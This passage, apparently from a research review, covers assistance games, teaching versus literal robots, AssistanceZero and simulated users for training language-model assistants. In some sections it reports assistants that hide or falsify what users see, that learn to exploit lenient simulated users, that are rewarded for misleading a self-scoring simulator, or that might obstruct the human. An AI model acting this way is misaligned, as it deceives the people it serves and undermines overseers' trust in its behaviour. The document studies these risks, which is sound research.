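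The theorem for many rounds requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a bound on the reward in a single round. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the bound is always more than four times that weight, so no choice of weights can satisfy the requirement unless γ is below 1/9. As stated, the guarantee therefore covers only an assistant that gives very little weight to the future. Nayebi also proves that if someone tampers with an assistant, no general procedure can determine whether the altered version will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

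Ranking deference first makes the assistant ask, but it doesn't ensure that the human answers correctly. To show that people will be better off on average, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer switches the assistant off whenever she should expect its plan to do more harm than good. The canteen customer might not do that. If the assistant wrongly concluded that she wanted cake and asked permission to order it, she would probably say yes on four days out of five.

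## Whether teaching and conversation reduce the reliance on the assumed model

When the canteen customer says yes to cake, she isn't trying to teach her assistant anything. Someone who knew how the assistant interprets behaviour could choose her actions to correct its mistakes, and an assistant that expected this could learn more from each action. If people teach well enough, designers might manage with a cruder human model.

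### Teaching an assistant that expects no lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in their navigation task, where the robot uses IRL to learn θ from a simulated person's steering. Each map had 3 or 10 features, which made nearby squares more or less rewarding, and θ gave each feature a weight between −1 and 1. For each of 500 randomly chosen values of θ, the researchers compared an expert demonstration, which simply earns as much reward as possible, with an instructive one. The instructive demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

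reward of τ − η × ‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) measures how much of each feature the path includes, φ(θ) is the amount the robot would expect on average from someone with her θ, and η sets how much reward she will give up to teach. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstrator visited both rewarding areas.

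Instructive demonstrations did better than expert ones on every measure: the robot's regret, the error in the inferred rewards, and the error in the paths predicted from those rewards. The robot wrongly assumed that the instructive demonstrations came from an expert, yet it learned more from them than it did when its human model was right. This is good evidence that teaching can make up for a wrong model, but the teacher was a program that used the robot's algorithm to design its demonstrations.

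People also teach without knowing the learner's algorithm. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first version 2016) reports an experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. Some people only played. The researchers told the others that a learner would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own. These teachers walked over more kinds of safe tile and often looped back, revisiting 1.38 squares on average, compared with 0.10 for the other players. A standard IRL algorithm inferred the rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths than from the other players', although it made no allowance for teaching. In a simpler task, some teachers swerved on the way to their goal, which the researchers'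 model of teaching had not predicted.

### Assistants that expect to be taught

A literal assistant interprets actions as though the person were simply doing the task. A pragmatic assistant assumes that she is pedagogic, meaning that she acts partly in order to teach. This creates a circle, because what her action conveys depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on what she meant to convey. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a policy and an interpretation that fit each other. Their human model is

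P(a | θ, b) ∝ exp(β × Q(a, b, θ))

Q is the total reward the team can expect if she takes action a while the robot's belief is b. It includes the benefit of whatever the robot learns from a, so informative actions become more probable.

In their cooking game, a person wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. On her second turn she does nothing. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it infers soup. A literal robot sees the same pause and fails to work out the recipe. With four possible recipes, the teams succeeded this often:

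| The person's reliability | Literal robot, person not teaching | Pragmatic robot, person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never errs | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little at β = 1, because the human's mistakes obscure her signals. The model also assumes that she can work out what the robot currently believes, and treats her errors about this as noise in her choices.

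Solving an assistance game normally requires assuming that the human always takes the best action. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this requirement. Its method calculates the value of each action the human could take, given how the robot plans to respond, and then applies a rule that turns those values into probabilities. The rule can be Boltzmann's or any other that depends only on the values, but designers still have to supply it.

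Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot's model doesn't match the person. The table shows how often simulated teams made the right recipe out of four. "Noisy" means Boltzmann-rational.

| The person's actual behaviour | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational non-teacher | Robot expects a noisy non-teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
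| Rational, teaches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy, teaches | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Rational, doesn't teach | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Noisy, doesn't teach | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The person's behaviour matters more here than the robot's expectations. If she teaches, three of the four robots succeed at least 96% of the time, including one that expects no teaching. If she doesn't, even a robot with the correct model often fails. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with a wider range of simulated people. Some of these were biased towards doing nothing, which made the test demanding because doing nothing can be a signal in this game.

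They also ran a small pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both a pragmatic and a literal robot. The pragmatic robot did much better when there were five recipes, but no better when there were two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. But the researchers had told them which robot expected to be taught, so the study doesn't show how a robot would do with people who hadn't been told. Many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots, which suggests that teaching comes naturally.

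### When the person isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for a robot to assume that a person is teaching when they aren't, or to assume that they aren't when they are. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who isn't teaching is equally likely to walk on either, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

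Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her on the pavement. A literal robot now thinks there is a two-thirds chance that grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot is certain of it, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could. To see what this costs, let a correct conclusion be worth 1, a wrong one 0, and a question cost 0.1. The literal robot asks whenever it sees her on the pavement, and the pragmatic robot never asks. The average payoffs are:

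| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| She teaches | 0.95 | 1 |
| She doesn't teach | 0.925 | 0.75 |

In this example, a robot that expects the human to teach gains 0.05 if she does and loses 0.175 if she doesn't, so the expectation is worthwhile only if more than about 78% of people teach. A literal robot draws too weak a conclusion from a teacher's behavior, while a pragmatic robot draws too strong a conclusion from a non-teacher's behavior and has no reason to check it.

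Milli and Dragan prove that the four payoffs come in this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. The pragmatic robot can't do worse than the literal one with a teacher, because its policy is the best response to teaching. A teacher does at least as well as a non-teacher with a literal robot, because a teacher is defined as someone who improves on the non-teacher's results with that robot. The literal robot can't do worse than the pragmatic one with a non-teacher, because its policy is the best response to her. The pairing of a pragmatic robot with a non-teacher therefore comes last or ties for last.

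Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths that people had taken across Ho and colleagues' coloured tiles. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot with non-teachers did significantly worse than the literal robot with teachers. More surprisingly, when people were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, although this difference was not statistically significant.

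Part of the explanation is that people vary. The non-teacher model fit 89.7% of the people who were just playing better than the teacher model did, but only 70.0% of those asked to teach were better described by the teacher model. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that 70% share of teachers, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too.

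Giving the pragmatic robot a model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour didn't help, even though the mixture predicted people's paths far better. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small numerical example, adapted here to cooking. Suppose three people want soup, and two of them start with onions and one with tomatoes. Six want salad, and four start with spinach and two with tomatoes. One model matches these frequencies exactly, so it predicts that a third of each group will start with tomatoes. If the robot starts with even odds between the recipes, seeing tomatoes doesn't change those odds, and it gives a probability of 1/8 to the correct recipes of all three people who start with tomatoes. Another model wrongly predicts that two-thirds of salad-makers will start with tomatoes. It predicts behaviour less well, but it raises that probability to 4/27. Its error happens to offset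 an error in the robot's prior, which gives the recipes even odds although two-thirds of these people want salad.

### Correcting a robot in one move

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the result, whether or not its human model is accurate. In the paper's example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two are already stacked, the person places the third, and the robot places the fourth. The person wants either a wide shape, with both remaining blocks at the side, or an L, with one at the side and one on top. The robot initially assigns probability b to the wide shape being the one she wants.

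A literal robot assumes that she chooses at random among the moves that would be right if she were building alone. For the wide shape, only the side is right. For the L, the side and the top are equally good. If she places her block at the side, the robot's probability for the wide shape becomes

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, this is only ⅓, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes an L. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants an L and puts its block at the side. So she gets an L whatever she does, as she would for any b below ⅓. Assuming that she is more reliable can't raise the ceiling, because the formula is already for someone who never makes a mistake.

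A pragmatic robot assumes that this literal robot sometimes errs, and considers how a teacher would deal with it. If she wants an L, putting her block on top removes the literal robot's doubt and makes it more likely to finish the shape correctly, so she will always put it there. A block at the side must therefore mean she wants the wide shape. After seeing that one move, the pragmatic robot is certain of the wide shape, however low b was, and puts its own block at the side.

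This result depends on several conditions, one of which is that the person is almost perfectly rational. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. If b is 0.2 and the imagined literal robot has a β of 1, someone who wants an L gains only 0.44 points on average by choosing the top over the side. If her own β is 2, she would still choose the side 29% of the time. A pragmatic robot that allowed for this would raise its probability for the wide shape only to 42% after seeing the side chosen, so it would still build an L. If her β were 5, the probability would reach 71%.

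The person and the robot must also arrive at the same code, which here means reasoning from the same imagined literal robot. The paper calls the result a focal point, a solution that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. Finally, each goal needs its own signal, and sending it must not hinder progress towards that goal. This game meets the second condition because the top is as good a step towards an L as the side. With three goals and two moves, at least two goals would have to share a signal, and the paper leaves such cases to future work.

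The pragmatic robot gives people more control only if they know the code. Someone who doesn't know it can give an order by accident. Suppose b = 0.2 is accurate and nobody is teaching. Half the people who want an L will place their block at the side, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong shape. It earns 1.2 points on average, compared with 1.6 for the literal robot. If everyone teaches, the pragmatic robot earns 2 and the literal robot still earns 1.6.

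### What the assistant lets the person see

In all these examples, both players see everything that happens apart from θ. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which the players may see only part of what happens, and find that an assistant that shares the person's goals can still have reasons to hide information from her.

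The assistant may know something it can't tell a user. Suppose she looks up which versions of a program she can install, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her computer. If it can only edit the list, it does best to remove the versions that won't work. If it can tell her everything it has observed, it never needs to hide anything, but reading messages takes time and she may misunderstand them.

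An assistant may also falsify what a person sees in order to learn about her. In another example, she chooses between two computers, both with ordinary processors, and the assistant needs to learn whether she would prefer one with graphics processors for a later job. It can describe one of the computers falsely and observe which she picks. She could reveal her preference through an agreed code, such as picking the first computer to mean graphics processors, but few people would think to do that. Letting her state her preference removes the assistant's reason to mislead her.

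The Boltzmann model itself can give the assistant a reason to withhold information. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary tells her which is better, and the full manual also tells her by how much. With a β of 1, the model predicts these average payoffs:

- Summary: she compares 4 with 0, chooses correctly 98.2% of the time and gets 3.93.
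- Manual: she chooses correctly 73.1% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% when it is 7, and gets 3.86.

The assistant therefore shows her the summary. But someone who would choose correctly with or without the summary gains nothing from seeing it, and loses the chance to learn how much the choice matters.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a person chooses one of five products. She and the assistant know different things about the products, and the assistant can hide some of them from her. When her choices were almost random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which made the choice for her. When she was more reliable, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. An assistant that underestimates her reliability could therefore take away choices she would have made well.

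The designers of such an assistant have to model what the user wants and what she knows, including what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it removes incompatible versions of a program, she can tell from the edited list which ones work; otherwise she may think the missing versions don't exist. An assistant that later tries to learn from her choice also needs to know which versions she thought she was choosing between.

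### Conversation and its conventions

Asking a question is often easier than arranging a choice that reveals what the user wants. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) treat conversation with a language-model assistant as an assistance game. The assistant lists several things the user might mean, and a language model scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The assistant then simulates answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks the question only if the improvement is worth the user's time.

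On a set of household tasks, this method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A system specially trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The method also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could correct an answer afterwards, asking first often had no benefit, according to the method. General-purpose reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions the more they reasoned.

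Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a different model of the user from the one that simulated users in the test, so the results show that conversation can work with an imperfect human model. But both models were prompted language models, so they may be more like each other than either is like a person. The assistant also assumes that a user who gets a wrong answer will correct it or end the conversation, and that the user's answers reflect what they want, so a guest who was being polite about a dull party would mislead it.

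An assumed user can also shape the questions an assistant learns to ask. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), researchers first trained an assistant with a simulated user who was too helpful. Whenever the assistant asked whether there was anything to add, the user revealed the next part of the hidden goal. The assistant soon learned to repeat vague questions like this. The researchers fixed the problem by changing the human model, training the assistant with a stricter simulated user instead.

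Interaction therefore doesn't remove the need to specify how behaviour reveals preferences. It can make errors in that specification less harmful, as it did when teachers helped literal robots. But an assistant that expects to be taught also needs to know which convention the person is using, because several may work equally well, like the two codes in the lava game.

Teaching by example can also be hardest for the people who most need to correct the assistant. After its first ten lunches, the first canteen assistant put such high odds on its user preferring cake that she would have to choose fruit seven days in a row before the odds favoured fruit. If she gives in to cake on 80% of days, independently of the day before, her chance of choosing fruit for seven straight days is about 1 in 78,000. Telling the assistant what she wants is much easier, but designers still have to decide how much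 weight to give her words relative to her lunch choices.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of making them expect more teaching. Their results favour starting with a literal robot, which doesn't assume that the person is trying to teach it. Such a robot can still benefit from teaching, and it is less likely than one that expects teaching to be misled by a person who isn't teaching. To teach it well, a person needs to see what it has concluded about her and know how to change those conclusions.

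## Whether a human model learned from data works at scale

Researchers have mostly tested teaching in games where the goals are a few recipes or block shapes. A useful assistant would face far more goals, and people whose behaviour nobody can write down as a formula. Laidlaw and colleagues addressed both problems with their AssistanceZero algorithm. Their game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games, and they learned their human model from recordings of people playing it.

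### Predicting the house and planning around the prediction

The game takes place in Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations that each hold air or one of nine kinds of block. The human and the assistant can move, place blocks and break them, but they can't talk. Only the human sees the plan of the house. The assistant doesn't need to know much about the plan to dig out a foundation once the human has marked its outline, but it needs to know a lot to add decorations.

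Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more frequent when high reward follows them. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but as an assistant that couldn't see the plan, it built nothing of the house. Its reward included points for the human's actions, which it could influence only indirectly, and even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes lost a point. Early in training, the clearest signal was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

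The best of many variants built 7% of the house, partly because the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this change could be dangerous, because the players no longer share a reward and the assistant may gain by stopping the human from doing her part.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by simulating sequences of moves before choosing one. Such a search needs to know where each move leads and what it is worth. An assistant knows neither, since the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on θ. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to estimate four things from the history of the game:

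- which of the assistant's actions look promising
- how much reward is still to come
- which kind of block the plan has at each location
- what the human will do next

The search tries an assistant action, draws a human action from the network's predictions, and scores the pair by averaging over the possible plans:

R̂(h, aᴴ, aᴿ) = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) × p̂(θ | h′)

Here h is the history, h′ is the history after both actions, and p̂ is the network's probability for each plan. The program keeps ten probabilities for each location instead of listing all 10⁴⁰⁰ plans, which is enough because the reward is a sum over individual blocks. This avoids the intractability that Shah had pointed out in optimal assistants, but few preferences can be split into separate parts this way. For example, whether someone wants a particular sofa depends on the rest of the room.

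The assistant gets its human model from training, in which the network plays thousands of games with a simulated human whose plan the researchers know. Training pushes p̂ towards the true plan. At best, p̂ becomes the posterior that Bayes' rule would give for those houses and that simulated human. Nobody has to write a formula for P(action | θ), but the assistant still depends on that distribution, which the simulated human's behaviour defines.

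In the first test, the simulated human imitated recorded players and built houses that had not appeared in training. Alone, it placed or broke blocks 200 times and completed 71% of the house. With AssistanceZero, it took 158 such actions, the pair completed 80%, and the assistant built 27% of the house. A version whose network had no memory of earlier steps did not help, which makes sense because the task is largely one of accumulating evidence.

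### How the simulated humans compared with real players

To build the human models, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions with five people. In half the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The researchers compared eight models of three types. Two were based on the assumption that people maximise reward, and one of these added randomness to approximate Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated the recordings. The last three used a method called piKL, which starts from an imitation model and searches for actions that earn more reward without straying far from what that model would do.

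The table shows one of the imitation models and one of the piKL models, both of which used all 18 sessions. The middle column converts the paper's measure of predictive accuracy into the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave to the next action of a player building alone.

| Human model | Probability of the player's actual next action | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
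| Reward-maximising with randomness (PPO) | 0.0005% | 99% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 0.1% | 100% |
| Imitation | 15% | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 14% | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models build too fast and predict people very badly. Imitation models predict people well but build too slowly, because their small errors accumulate. Adding search brings the speed close to that of real players. It also assumes that people are trying to complete the plan and mostly succeed, an assumption that doesn't come from the recordings. The researchers had to choose how strongly the search favours reward, and they balanced accurate prediction against human speed.

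They also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all of them. Assistants trained with piKL humans did best overall, and those trained with reward-maximising humans did worst. In most pairings the assistant still reduced the human's work without leaving more of the house unfinished. So in this game, a wrong human model usually made the assistant less helpful rather than harmful.

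For the study with real people, the researchers used the assistant trained with the piKL model in the table. Sixteen players each built one house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated the experienced helper, and with an expert human. The order of the conditions varied between players, because people build faster once they know a house. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, players gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several players were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others.

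The comparison with imitation is less impressive than it looks because the imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, because a single action such as moving left is hard for a rater to judge. The result for AssistanceZero is solid for a small study, and the players' ratings are consistent with the reduction in their work.

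### Who supplied θ

This is the best evidence against the claim that designers can't get a good enough human model for a large problem. Eighteen sessions with five people were enough to train an assistant that helped 16 players build houses that weren't in its training data. But each person in the recorded sessions saw the plan as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, so the researchers knew θ and could learn how people with a known θ behave. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to such data. Everyday behaviour doesn't come with a known θ, so designers would have to supply it some other way.

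Assigning goals also removes many of the errors that matter most. Suppose researchers build a model of lunch choices by the same method. They tell some participants to aim for fruit and others for cake, and everyone takes the assigned food on 98% of days, because it is easy to turn down cake when you are paid to. The resulting model would be accurate about those participants. But if an assistant used it to interpret the canteen customer's eight cake days and two fruit days, the odds that she wants cake would be (0.98/0.02)⁶, or about 14 billion to 1, compared with 163,000 to 1 under the crude Boltzmann model. Minecraft players given a blueprint make mistakes too, but they have little reason to act against the goal or to be wrong about what it is.

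The game also guarantees that the truth lies in Θ, because every possible house is a possible plan. If a player wanted to lay the last block herself, no plan could express that preference, and the assistant would finish the house for her.

Outside experiments, people often can't state their goals in full. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, cite a 2008 study in which people listing their objectives for a decision left out some they later recognised as important. They argue that inference alone can't establish what someone wants to pursue, and propose that AI systems keep an explicit record of a user's goals, suggest additions, and let the user endorse or reject them. Such records would give designers something closer to a labelled θ. Designers would still need to judge when an endorsement reflects what the person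 wants, since people may approve a well-worded suggestion without much thought.

### The recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model as the assistant in an assistance game. The actions are chat messages, and the state is the conversation so far. θ is a written task description drawn from a large collection. A second language model is given the description and plays the human, perhaps after further training on real chats. A third model is also given the description and judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant sees only the conversation, so it has a reason to ask questions. It gets no reward for fooling the simulated human unless it also fools the judge.

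Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did something very close to this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They had a language model summarise what each user in a large collection of real chats was trying to achieve, and used that summary as the hidden goal. They then trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. One simulated user was an ordinary language model instructed to play a person, and another was the same model after further training on what real users had written.

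In the main test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the data-based simulator won 58% of comparisons against the untrained assistant. The one trained with the role-playing model won 51%, which is no better than chance, even though its training score, measured in conversations with that model, had risen from 69 to 89 out of 100. Almost none of what it learned about satisfying its human model carried over to people.

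The same experiment provides the most direct evidence on scale. The assistants improved significantly when Suh and colleagues used larger data-based simulators, but not when they used larger role-playing models. On a benchmark of real user requests judged by language models, assistants trained with data-based simulators of 7 and 14 billion parameters had a win rate of 68% against the untrained assistant, and a simulator of 32 billion raised this to 75%. More capacity seems to help when the model has human behaviour to fit. When the two kinds of simulator were the same size, the assistant trained with the data-based one had its largest lead in creative writing. The difference was not significant in maths or coding, where success depends less on understanding the user.

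However, a language model inferred the hidden goals in this experiment from what people had typed. If someone asked for a longer essay when she needed a clearer one, the inferred goal would probably be a longer essay, and the mistake would carry over to the simulator, the judge and the assistant. The labelling of the data therefore relies on a model of how people's words relate to their goals. The preference votes provide a partial check, but people can vote for a reply that doesn't serve them well.

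The choice of judge also matters. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares rewards from an external judge with rewards from the simulated user itself. All the assistants trained in the paper improved on the original model. But a simulated user that scores the conversation can reward an assistant for misleading it. The recipe's separate judge was meant to reduce that incentive.

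### How closely simulated users match real ones

Several studies have replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with real people. The largest, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had 451 people work through 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models on a 100-point index of similarity to human users. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, and the best model scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too polite and too alike. They gave all their information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

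An assistant that trains with such users can draw the wrong conclusion from silence. Suppose one customer in five is vegetarian. Simulated vegetarians say so in their first message 95% of the time, while real ones do so 40% of the time. When a customer doesn't mention it, the chance that she is vegetarian is 13%, but an assistant that learned from the simulation puts it at about 1% and so doesn't ask.

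In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. On tasks where the agent succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with Americans 39% of the time. On the hardest tasks, it succeeded 0% of the time in simulation and 31% of the time with people. Part of that gap may be chance, because the researchers classed a task as hardest when the agent had failed it in all five simulated runs. The average gap between simulated and real success was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An assistant trained on these simulations would probably misread some groups of people more often than others.

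Simulators built for the purpose come closer to real people. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report that one agent succeeded with 64% of real customers and with 82–84% of those played by three leading commercial models. With every specially trained simulator, the agent's success rate was within about ten points of its rate with real customers. Their own simulator learned partly from chats in which people had explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. It was also trained to reproduce 13 awkward habits found in those chats, such as gradually changing the requirements or refusing to clarify.

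The explanations are valuable because they supply some of what ordinary records lack, but they are only what people said about their reasons. Bob the smoker might sincerely explain that he likes smoking. Agents trained with this simulator scored 29.5 on average across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they did better with all nine unfamiliar simulated users in the test. Phan and colleagues did not test the trained agents with people, which is the test that matters most given what happened to the role-playing assistant in Suh and colleagues' study.

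### Whether training produces an uncertain assistant

Shah's main reason not to work on assistance games would remain even if the simulated user were perfect. In deep learning, training searches a huge space of possible programs for one that performs well. To provide the safety that an assistance game promises, that program must itself reason like an assistant, keeping track of what the person might want and narrowing it down from what she does. But training only constrains the program's behavior on the training examples. Many programs behave the same way on those examples, and only some of them reason like an assistant. Shah would be much keener on assistance games if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search, where designers write the reasoning themselves.

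Suppose two programs have learned to book travel. One holds probabilities for what the customer wants and asks a question when the answer would change the booking. The other has learned to ask whenever the request is short. If ambiguous requests were always short in training, nobody could tell the programs apart by their scores. But if a customer later sends a long, detailed request that doesn't say which of two airports called San José she means, the first program asks her and the second books a flight without asking.

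AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off its search after training and let the network choose actions directly. During search, the program uses its stated probabilities for θ to compute the value of its actions. Without search, those probabilities don't directly affect its choice, and the results don't show whether the network still reasons about θ internally or follows habits it learned from the search.

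The best reply is to keep the uncertainty where designers can inspect it. AssistanceZero partly does this when its search is on, since designers can read its probabilities for θ and compare them with the true plans of new houses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues go further with a conversational assistant that uses language models but leaves the final choice between asking and acting to ordinary code. Because the designers wrote that step, the assistant doesn't depend on training to make it act on its uncertainty. It can also use the most capable language models available without retraining them. Its hypotheses about what the user wants are sentences, so the set of hypotheses doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) formalizes this idea as an "open-universe" assistance game, for goals that are open-ended and change during a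 conversation.

This answers Shah's point about how the assistant uses its uncertainty, but it doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty is correct. Learned networks still propose the hypotheses, weigh them, simulate the user's replies and estimate how good each outcome would be. If the language model never proposes that the customer might mean the other San José, the code's comparison of asking with acting will show no benefit from asking. The weights are ratings generated by the language model, used instead of the probabilities it assigns to text because those can shift with typos or length. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated user agreed with human judges on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, which is good but imperfect. They have yet to test the assistant with real users.

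The method also looks only one question ahead, and it has to compete with systems that learn the whole task at once. If those systems are more capable, developers will be tempted to use them and rely on training alone to make them ask questions. This seems unlikely to work, because the general-purpose reasoning models in the same study asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.
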